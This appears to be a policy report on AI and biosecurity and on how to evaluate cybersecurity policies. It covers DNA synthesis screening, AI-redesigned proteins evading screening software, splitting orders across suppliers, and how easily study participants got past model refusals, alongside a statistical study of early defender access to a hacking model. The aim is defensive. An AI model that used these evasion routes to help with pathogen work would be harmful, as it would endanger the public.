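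An attacker with a design or a plan must still obtain materials, grow organisms, produce enough of them, keep them potent and spread them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks in the early 1990s apparently killed nobody. AI can give advice about this physical work but can do little of it so far. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) warns that automated laboratories could change that.

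### What happened when beginners worked with AI

In the largest published laboratory trial, held in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' misuse filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence.

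Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

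The AI group did make more progress within the tasks. On 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, more people finished in the AI group than in the other group. When the task was growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

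AI helps much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. In a small 2025 Anthropic trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the company's Claude Opus 4 model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet.

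A lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing, may explain part of the weak laboratory result, but not all of it. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that 2026 models are more accurate and get some choices right that the 2025 models got wrong. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue against relying on inexperience for security. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the beginners without AI learned to keep human cells alive.

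Newer models still manage laboratory research poorly. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the grading criteria. Tests with one-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but failed to apply it. An experienced scientist could supply such hints, so AI may currently help a trained attacker more than a beginner.

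Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with late-2026 models. The 2025 result is decent evidence about the models it tested, but those are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about current ones. If a government waited for a clear rise in the success rate before acting, the danger would already have arrived.

### Why preventing access matters more than in software

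A software maker can send one patch to a billion devices, but protecting people against a new virus takes much longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first fully tested vaccine was authorised a record 326 days later. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

Searching for dangers also helps defenders less in biology than in software. Defenders can get software flaws fixed once they find them, so more searching by both sides eventually helps defenders. But discovering how to make a virus more dangerous doesn't remove the threat, and each additional person who learns the method could cause harm. Telling a vaccine maker privately and publishing the method after 90 days would leave almost everyone unprotected. The argument for giving powerful hacking models to as many defenders as possible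 therefore doesn't apply to the most dangerous biological skills.

Biology does offer one advantage that software lacks. An attacker needs physical materials, and somebody has to supply them.

### Checking orders for DNA

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from specialised companies. A company that screens its orders checks who the customer is and compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. If there is a match, staff ask what the DNA is for and can refuse the order. The weakness of leaving screening to suppliers became obvious in 2006, when one sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without proper checks. Many large suppliers have since screened voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but smaller ones screen less consistently.

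| | Main duty | Who must comply | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Buy only from suppliers that check every customer and every order of at least 50 genetic letters | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Loss of funding, with up to five years' exclusion | Issued 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 |
| UK | Suppliers check customers and sequences | Nobody, because it is guidance | None | Published October 2024 |
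| EU | Suppliers screen orders for high-risk products | Businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5% of yearly worldwide revenue | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |

The new American policy is much stronger than the 2024 rules it replaces. According to the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the standards agency NIST will test screening software and suppliers instead of accepting companies' own assurances. The software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New ones must block any job that approved software hasn't cleared.

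Private companies and individuals who take no federal money can still buy from suppliers that check nothing. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, describes other gaps that experts found. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that a buyer could divide an order among suppliers so that none recognises it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rule does not cover benchtop machines already in use. NIST also has a great deal of work to do in 340 days, and the funding for it is not guaranteed.

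Congress could close the largest gap by requiring every gene synthesis supplier that sells in the United States to screen its orders. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would do this and add audits and simulated attacks. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Leading American DNA makers signed too, so support isn't limited to AI companies, which have an interest in safeguards that other industries operate. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

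Such a law would also increase screening outside the US. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers account for 30–40% of purchases, and that roughly half of the world's orders would be screened because foreign suppliers who wanted to keep those buyers would comply. China has no national screening rule, although large suppliers such as BGI screen voluntarily.

Britain's guidance is sensible but voluntary. Under it, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The EU's proposal would be binding and, as White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* notes, would also cover benchtop machines. But it is part of a much larger bill on the biotechnology industry, so a dispute about another part of the bill can delay it. In June ministers were arguing over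 how long drug makers should keep their monopolies, according to Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026).

Even if most suppliers screen orders, an attacker refused by one can try another. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal for 2030 of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that 80% screen and that screening works at nine-tenths of those. Then 72% of suppliers would stop a dangerous order. An attacker who tried three suppliers at random would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that failed to stop the order, but a 98% chance of being noticed by at least one. Reporting refused orders to one authority and acting quickly on the reports is therefore at least as valuable as the refusals themselves.

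### When AI redesigns a dangerous protein

Software that screens DNA orders mostly looks for resemblance to known threats. Someone could use AI design tools to change much of a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its shape and function, which might make the DNA order for it look harmless.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues used AI to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four biosecurity screening programs. The programs were good at recognising the original proteins but much less reliable with the variants, and the weakest flagged fewer than a quarter of them. After the team worked with the software makers on updates, the programs flagged on average 72% of all the variants and 97% of those that seemed most likely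 to work.

The 97% figure matters more because a variant that has lost its function is harmless, but about 3% of the variants judged most likely to work still got through. The team predicted function by computer and made none of the proteins, so some variants in the likeliest group may not work and some outside it might.

In a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cut redesigned sequences into short pieces. Two of the four updated programs reliably recognised pieces of only 50 genetic letters without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. The new American 50-letter threshold is therefore technically achievable.

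Defenders could make these updates quickly because screening software can be patched, unlike human biology, but the updates may not keep working. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* warns that protein design will gradually weaken screening as designs become less similar to known threats. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that predicts what a protein does, starting with toxins, the easiest case. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a trial watermark that Google DeepMind has built for AI-designed proteins. The watermark could help a supplier trace a design to a responsible laboratory, but an attacker would choose a tool that doesn't add one.

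### Access to biological models and data

Many specialised biological models come from universities, which usually publish them in full. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* lists alternatives, including access controls, usage records, refusal of dangerous requests and restricted training data. A developer could keep the riskiest models on its own servers and let approved scientists send requests, just as AI companies already give vetted defenders access to hacking models. Developers should restrict models that can usefully predict how to make a virus spread more easily, but most biological models, such as those that predict how crop enzymes fold, should stay open.

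Training data may be a better place for control. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data. Retraining a model on the excluded data can undo this, so filtering works best if the most sensitive data is also hard to get. Very little data is that sensitive, and most of it is laboratory results that link particular genetic changes to how well a pathogen spreads, harms people or escapes immunity. Governments can't recall results that are already public, so they should concentrate on new ones, which often come from experiments they fund.

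Wittmann's team, for example, deposited its redesigned sequences with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva that reviews researchers' applications for access. This lets other scientists check the study without the sequences appearing online.

The United States also adopted a policy on high-risk research in July 2026. It directs researchers, institutions and funders to assess dangerous work and holds them accountable for reporting it (Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026)). Such a policy could require researchers to plan how they will handle the data before an experiment begins, which is much easier than restricting results afterwards.

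### Filters on general models and exceptions for researchers

In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar step in July with its ChatGPT agent. Both companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and use separate filters, as they do against hacking.

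These safeguards have been unreliable. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses. Much of that information also has ordinary uses, so the figure doesn't show that the models provided the most dangerous details. Still, the result shows that a refusal in one conversation is weak evidence of what a patient user can obtain.

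Tighter filters would block more scientists. Suppose people hold a million conversations about biology with a model each day, and ten of those conversations are with people planning an attack. A filter that stops nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will interrupt about 10,000 legitimate conversations a day. If scientists with approved accounts hold 80% of the legitimate conversations and skip the filter, it will wrongly interrupt about 2,000. Giving vetted scientists this access lets a developer apply a stricter filter to everyone else.

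Biology already has institutions that can do much of the vetting. A university's biosafety committee knows which pathogens a laboratory may handle, and an AI developer could lift its restrictions only for that work. A group developing an influenza vaccine doesn't need unrestricted help with other viruses. Narrow exceptions also limit the damage an insider can do. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, and he would have passed most checks of identity and employment.

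### Detecting an outbreak and protecting people

Some attackers will get past these safeguards, and pandemics will also occur naturally. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats detection, response and the ability to trace an attack as forms of deterrence, since an attacker has less to gain from a country that can limit the harm and identify who caused it. These capabilities may deter a state, but they would do less to deter someone who wanted to kill people and didn't mind being caught.

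Broad sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, such as wastewater from a city or an airliner, so unlike most medical tests, it can reveal a virus that nobody already suspected. Analysts then watch for unfamiliar sequences that become more common each week. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 20 days earlier means catching it at 1/32 of the size. Sequencing so much material is expensive because nearly all of it is harmless, and an early alarm is useless unless somebody has the authority to act on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) judges the US system structurally incapable of detecting and responding to some kinds of threat.

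Protective equipment can work before anyone has identified the disease. US workplace rules assume that a well-fitted half-mask respirator cuts the wearer's exposure to airborne contaminants to a tenth. Reusable respirators last for months if the wearer changes the filters. If each one cost $30, a government could equip ten million nurses, power-station operators, food workers and other essential staff for $300 million. The staff would need fitting and practice beforehand, which governments tend to neglect when they buy a stockpile.

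Cleaner indoor air protects people who have taken no precautions. Fans, filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove or disable airborne germs. Cleaning or replacing a classroom's air six times an hour instead of twice eventually reduces the average concentration of germs from a sick pupil to about a third of what it would have been. This helps little against infection at close range. Evidence that cleaner air prevents infections in real buildings is also weaker than the physics would suggest. A randomised trial of ultraviolet units in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found at most a modest fall in respiratory infections. Hospitals and schools could still benefit every winter, so the investment could be worthwhile even without an attack.

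Vaccines and treatments take longest. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccines, aims to have one ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new threat. AI can shorten the design stage, but Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in about two days without today's models, and trials, manufacturing and delivery took nearly all the rest of the year. Governments could save more time by testing vaccines against whole families of viruses now and paying factories to stay ready. American policy has been inconsistent. The health department cancelled nearly $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects in August 2025, and a year later the administration was rebuilding its biosecurity work out of fear of AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*.

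### Do controls slow medicine, and do open models defeat them?

Scientists develop medicines using the same DNA, data and models that an attacker might misuse. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's ability to expand biological defences deserves at least as much attention as its dangers. Rules that make a researcher wait a week for an answer about a new virus may delay help that patients need. They can also favour large suppliers that can afford lawyers and compliance staff.

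DNA screening would hinder little legitimate research, because most orders match nothing dangerous. *Closing the implementation gap* notes that IBBIS gives away screening software, so small suppliers needn't build their own. Broad restrictions on models could hinder research much more, because scientists can't always say beforehand which questions will matter. Controls on models and data should therefore cover only the few capabilities that would make a severe attack much easier, and developers should have to answer a vetted laboratory's application for access within days.

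Open models escape most controls on AI companies, and they trail closed ones by only a few months. By October 2027, when the American screening policy takes full effect, attackers may well be able to download general models as capable as today's best. This is a strong objection to relying on filters in ChatGPT or Claude, but a much weaker one to screening, because a DNA supplier checks an order in the same way whichever model helped to write it.

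Gronvall notes that people can alter DNA without ordering a dangerous sequence. A government that tightens screening of DNA orders therefore also has to control who can obtain and work with the pathogens that laboratories already keep.

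## Testing whether a policy worked

The number of attacks rises and falls for many reasons besides policy. Google counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to Paganini's *Google GTIG* (2026). A government that passed a security law at the start of 2024 could have credited it with that year's 22% fall, but if the same law had passed a year later, critics could have blamed the law for a 15% rise.

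To find out what a policy did, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) reports that security incidents fell by an average of 35% at 15 organisations after they adopted new controls. The controls may well have helped, but if the organisations adopted them after an unusually bad year, incidents would probably have fallen anyway. Data from similar organisations that didn't adopt the controls would show how large a fall to expect without them.

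### Comparing firms with and without Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing offers the best test so far of early access for defenders, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to some firms and barred others. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the flaws that the two groups disclosed between October 2025 and September 2026, six months either side of the launch. The 13 firms with access were the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none could join. These firms had Chinese AI models, so the study doesn't compare firms that had AI with firms that had none.

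Mosk used a method called difference-in-differences, which measures how much more one group changed than another. Suppose a firm with access goes from 30 disclosures a month to 90, while a firm without access goes from 5 to 7. The first firm's count tripled, while the second's grew by a factor of 1.4. If both counts would have grown at the same rate without access, then access multiplied disclosures by 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1.

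Logarithms turn that division into a subtraction, so the study's main result is a difference in logarithms, 0.784. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of 0.784 converts this back to a ratio of 2.19, which means that firms with access disclosed about 119% more flaws than they otherwise would have. That is about 36 extra flaws per firm per month, compared with an average of 29 before the launch. The percentage is slightly approximate because Mosk added one to every count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With only 13 firms, the uncertainty is large, and a method suited to such small groups gives a plausible range of 40% to 242%.

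The comparison assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. Nobody can prove that, but the groups did not diverge significantly in the months before the firms got access, and Mosk found no sign that China had changed its disclosure rules. The result doesn't depend on any one company, since leaving out each Glasswing firm in turn gives estimates between 0.691 and 0.872. Other versions of the comparison change the size of the effect much more.

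| Comparison | Coefficient | Change in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | 0.784 | +119% |
| Chinese firms, giving more weight to firms with many flaws | 1.136 | +211% |
| Chinese firms, allowing for the earlier release of Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.486 | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, until May 2026 | 0.339 | +40% |
| Chinese firms, pretending that the launch was a year earlier | −0.034 | −3% |

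The imaginary launch shows no effect, as it should. The comparison with large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, is more troubling. These firms resemble the Glasswing members more closely than a Chinese router maker does, but the rise relative to them was only 40%, and the statistical evidence for it is weaker. This is partly because the comparison covers just two months after the launch, when disclosures had only begun to climb. Mosk had to stop in May because some of these firms may have joined Glasswing when it expanded in June. But the non-Chinese firms could also use other American models, which may have given them some of the same benefit.

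Oracle's disclosures show why the comparison becomes unreliable after May. Before the launch, the company disclosed about 28 flaws a month, but from June to September it disclosed 719 a month. Outsiders don't know whether Oracle had Mythos Preview, so they can't tell whether the increase is an effect of Anthropic's scheme or evidence that firms could do the same without it.

The estimate falls to 63% after accounting for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public in February. That is probably too low, because the calculation attributes March's rise to Opus, even though Glasswing's partners were already using Mythos Preview that month.

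The study also can't separate the effect of the model from that of Anthropic's credits, the problem Epoch AI raised. In July, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 2,500 serious flaws, roughly five times the record before Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI (2026) thinks growing interest in finding flaws may account for part of the increase. A government deciding whether to restrict a particular model needs to know how much the model itself contributed, but one deciding whether to fund another Glasswing doesn't, since it would be funding the whole programme.

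### Who found the extra flaws, and whether makers fixed them

The increase was largest for high-impact flaws, which rose to about two and a half times their expected number. Flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without a password doubled. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not simply clearing out old reports.

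The firms' own security teams went from about 4 finds a month per firm to 32, which Mosk considers the most direct evidence that access to the model mattered. But that increase accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Reports from people outside the affected firm rose from 18 a month to 54, and most of those people presumably didn't have Mythos Preview. The total therefore includes much activity that early access doesn't directly explain.

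Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for finding a flaw in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. These researchers moved to software where they weren't competing with Mythos Preview. Outside reports to the Glasswing firms still rose overall because newcomers arrived. The 57% figure is somewhat uncertain because these researchers' share of the work may already have been falling in 2025. The drop is also small in absolute terms, at about one fewer flaw every two years for a typical researcher who had concentrated on Glasswing code.

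If the pattern is real, early access helped some firms that never received it. The pattern would also slightly bias the main comparison, because researchers who moved to Chinese products would have raised disclosures in the comparison group and made Glasswing's effect look smaller than it was.

The discovery of more flaws could have left software makers with too many to fix. To check, Mosk used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers and records when each maker fixes them. Relative to other makers, Glasswing firms fixed these flaws at least as quickly as before, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package software for users, also kept up, releasing fixes in a median of one day.

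Those figures cover only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while the study's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. A large backlog of unfixed flaws, like the one in open-source software, could have built up without appearing in the figures.

### A smaller share of exploited flaws, but no fewer attacks

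The study found that before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not measurably change.

Suppose attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws, or 1.4%. If disclosures rise to 2,190 and attackers exploit the same 14, the share falls to 0.64%, a drop of 54%, even though the policy has prevented no attacks. The study's other estimate, a 211% rise in disclosures, fits better here because, like the exploited share, it gives more weight to firms with many flaws. With that rise, disclosures would reach about 3,110 and the share would fall to 0.45%, a drop of 68%. Disclosing more flaws that nobody attacks could therefore explain the entire two-thirds fall.

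The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall even while they exploit more flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the number of flaws newly known to be exploited rose by 10% across all software in the first half of 2026. Published flaws rose by 45%, so the share fell by about a quarter. Single months are even weaker evidence. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that attackers had exploited three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release and one of the 1,415 in October's. The share fell by 77%, although the number of exploited flaws differed by only two.

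The study is too small to show whether Glasswing reduced attacks. The Glasswing firms together had only about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 68% to a rise of about 38%.

The fall in the exploited share was concentrated in zero-days, the flaws that attackers were already using when the maker published them. The zero-day share dropped by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and 60% relative to the large non-Chinese ones. Some drop was inevitable, because makers often learn of a zero-day when somebody notices an attack, while a flaw that a firm finds by searching its own code is, almost by definition, one that nobody has noticed in an attack. The result therefore suggests that the firms found flaws that attackers weren't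 yet using, but it isn't evidence that attackers would have used them later.

If Glasswing is pre-empting attackers, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. It hadn't fallen six months after the launch, but Mosk points out that before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used in that period. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, or 24 in half a year, so even a drop to 16 could easily be chance.

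Attackers had enough material to work with, since the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, roughly in line with disclosures. They may use more of this code now, because they could not download a model as good as Mythos Preview until the study period was nearly over.

### What Mosk's data cannot show

Mosk could see when makers released patches but not when users installed them. This matters because attackers move quickly, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). A hospital that installs every patch after 30 days always has about a month's worth of published, unfixed flaws. If its suppliers disclose flaws at twice the rate, it has twice as many unfixed at any moment. Early access could therefore have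 helped users who patch quickly while exposing those who patch slowly.

Catalogues of exploited flaws might not show whether a policy worked. They count flaws rather than attacks, as Hinton notes of the US government's list, so a flaw that attackers use against one company counts the same as one they use against 10,000. They also miss attacks that nobody detects. Detection is especially slow for Chinese products, where the first evidence of exploitation typically appears 175 days after a flaw is published, compared with the day of publication for Glasswing firms. In the main study window, attackers exploited only eight flaws in Chinese products within three months, which is little data for a comparison.

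The study therefore supports only the claim that early access, together with the money that came with it, led large firms to find and disclose many more serious flaws. It is still unknown whether their customers suffered fewer attacks.

### Rolling out a subsidy in random order

Governments can test a policy more reliably when they design it themselves. Suppose a government wants to subsidise security tools and engineers for water utilities but can serve only half of them in the first year. If the best-organised utilities apply first, they will probably have fewer incidents than the rest even without the subsidy. If the government draws lots to decide who goes first, the two groups should differ only by chance and in whether they received the subsidy.

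Researchers have already run randomised security trials. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020), Maass, Stöver and colleagues randomly chose which owners of 4,754 misconfigured websites to warn. Of the owners they warned, 56.6% fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of those they didn't. Without the second group, the researchers would have credited the warnings with fixes that owners were going to make anyway.

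The main difficulty is numbers, because serious incidents are uncommon. Suppose that 10% of utilities have one each year and the subsidy reduces this to 7%. The number of utilities needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93] ÷ (0.10 − 0.07)² ≈ 1,350

The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a nonexistent effect to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call 80% power. With only 200 utilities in each group, the government would expect 20 incidents in one group and 14 in the other, and would have about a 19% chance of detecting a real effect.

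| What the trial tries to detect | Organisations per group |
|---|---|
| Yearly incidents fall from 10% to 5% | 430 |
| Yearly incidents fall from 10% to 7% | 1,350 |
| Yearly incidents fall from 10% to 8.5% | 5,850 |
| Utilities that patch within 14 days rise from 40% to 50% | 385 |

The third row shows the case where the subsidy works but only half of the utilities use it. The evaluator still has to count every utility that was offered the subsidy, because those that use it are probably better organised than the rest. Halving the average effect means the trial needs to be more than four times as large, so it is worth spending money to help utilities use the subsidy.

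The test in the last row is quicker, since scans of internet-facing systems could show within three months whether subsidised utilities patch faster. Faster patching doesn't guarantee fewer incidents, but if patching hasn't improved, the government needn't wait a year to change the programme.

Utilities that share an IT provider should enter the programme together. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) warns that participants in different groups can learn about each other through a common provider, and a provider might also improve security for all its customers at once. Randomly selecting providers instead of individual utilities avoids these problems but requires a larger trial. If each provider served ten utilities whose results were slightly correlated (0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1), the government would need about 45% more utilities.

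Subsidised utilities will have better monitoring, so they may report more incidents because they notice more. The trial should therefore count only incidents that any utility would notice, such as an interruption to service. Attackers who fail at a subsidised utility may also move on to one still waiting for its subsidy, which would make the subsidy look more effective than it is. The government could check for this by subsidising a larger share of utilities in some regions than in others, and seeing whether waiting utilities have more incidents where that share is larger.

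One objection is that half of the utilities go without help for a year. In *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), another trial of security warnings, the researchers warned the comparison group after a month. A trial that counts yearly incidents has to make that group wait longer. But if the budget can't cover every utility at once, some have to wait anyway, and a lottery is at least as fair as first come, first served. Both groups should get urgent warnings and emergency help throughout.

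### One measure for each policy

Evaluators can also look too early. Under the 90-day convention that Anthropic describes, a flaw that a Glasswing firm found on the launch date, 7 April, might have become public on 6 July, and attackers might then have exploited it for three months, until 4 October. An evaluation in May would have missed both the disclosure and any exploitation that followed.

Evaluators have to test safeguards against the rarest disasters directly. Biological attacks were already rare before DNA screening, so a decade without one would be little evidence that screening works. An evaluator could place disguised orders to see whether screening catches them.

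| Policy | Outcome to measure | Compare with | Earliest useful date | Likeliest false signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders | Number of zero-days in members' products | Similar firms that got access later | Mid-2027 | The exploited share falls because disclosures rise |
| Delaying a closed model's release | Serious flaws patched before general release | A similar model released without a delay | Three months after the next delay | No attacks during the delay, when there might have been none anyway |
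| Filtering or delaying open models | Months by which open models trail closed ones in hacking tests | Developers that neither filter nor delay | Mid-2027 | A low score because testers spent too little |
| Containment rules for dangerous tests | Share of staged violations that monitors catch | The same trials before the rules | March 2027 | Fewer reports because developers hide incidents |
| 30-day disclosure deadline | Share of serious flaws patched by day 30 | Similar flaws under a 90-day limit | April 2027 | Hasty patches that leave the flaw open |
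| Paying maintainers | Serious flaws fixed per month | Projects that lots assign to later payment | Six months after the first payments | Projects fix the easy flaws first |
| Subsidies for utilities | Patches installed within 14 days, then yearly incidents | Utilities that lots assign to wait | Three months for patches, a year for incidents | Better monitoring finds more incidents |
| Binding patch deadlines | Exposed systems still unpatched after 14 days | Organisations just too small for the rule | Three months after the rule starts | Organisations block the scanner |
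| 90-day limit on keeping government flaws secret | Share of kept flaws that others find | Flaws kept under yearly reviews | A year after the change | Agencies exempt more flaws from review |
| Fresh evidence for military targets | Wrong labels per 1,000 targets in an independent check | Targets approved before the rule | Weeks after the rule starts | Civilian deaths fall because there are fewer strikes |
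| DNA screening | Share of disguised test orders that suppliers stop and report | Suppliers outside the rule | Early 2028 | A year without an attack |

### Fixing thresholds in advance

Anyone who chooses a measure after seeing the results can usually find one that suits them. A supporter of Glasswing could cite the two-thirds fall in the exploited share, while an opponent could cite the unchanged number of exploited flaws. They could also choose between estimates of the rise in known exploited flaws, which was 10% in Garrity's count, 37% in the one that Hinton reports, and almost 100% in a Google figure cited in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). Garrity also puts the median time from publication to known exploitation at 80 days, while Rapid7 reports 71% within a week. All these figures could be correct, because the sources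 cover different flaws and periods.

Chance can also make an ineffective policy look effective. If a policy does nothing and an evaluator checks ten independent measures, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is about a 40% risk that at least one will show an apparent effect.

Before a policy starts, a government or developer should therefore publish what it will measure, when it will check, what result would make it change course, and what it would then do. For example, if attackers find 30% of flaws a month, Anthropic's 30-day disclosure deadline helps only when maintainers patch about half of the flaws in time. Anthropic could commit now to restoring a longer deadline in May if maintainers patch fewer than half of the serious flaws it reports in January and February. Without such a commitment, it could respond to a low patch rate by deciding that maintainers just need more time to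 adapt.

A threshold also has to be larger than the normal variation in what is being measured. If the test for continuing a policy had been a 20% fall in zero-days, a policy that did nothing would have passed in 2024. Companies with products to sell shouldn't be the only ones setting the thresholds for their own subsidised programmes, and somebody independent should do the counting.

The underlying records can change too. Epoch AI raised its figure for the highest monthly count of serious flaws before Mythos Preview from about 440 to 490, because organisations revise old entries. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its zero-day counts may also change as past incidents come to light. By mid-2026, the number of published flaws was more than 46% above forecast, and APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes part of the excess to changes in how organisations report flaws.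 An evaluator should save a copy of the records on the agreed date and apply the same counting rules to both groups. If a change in reporting makes a threshold meaningless, officials should replace it before they see the results, and publish their reason.
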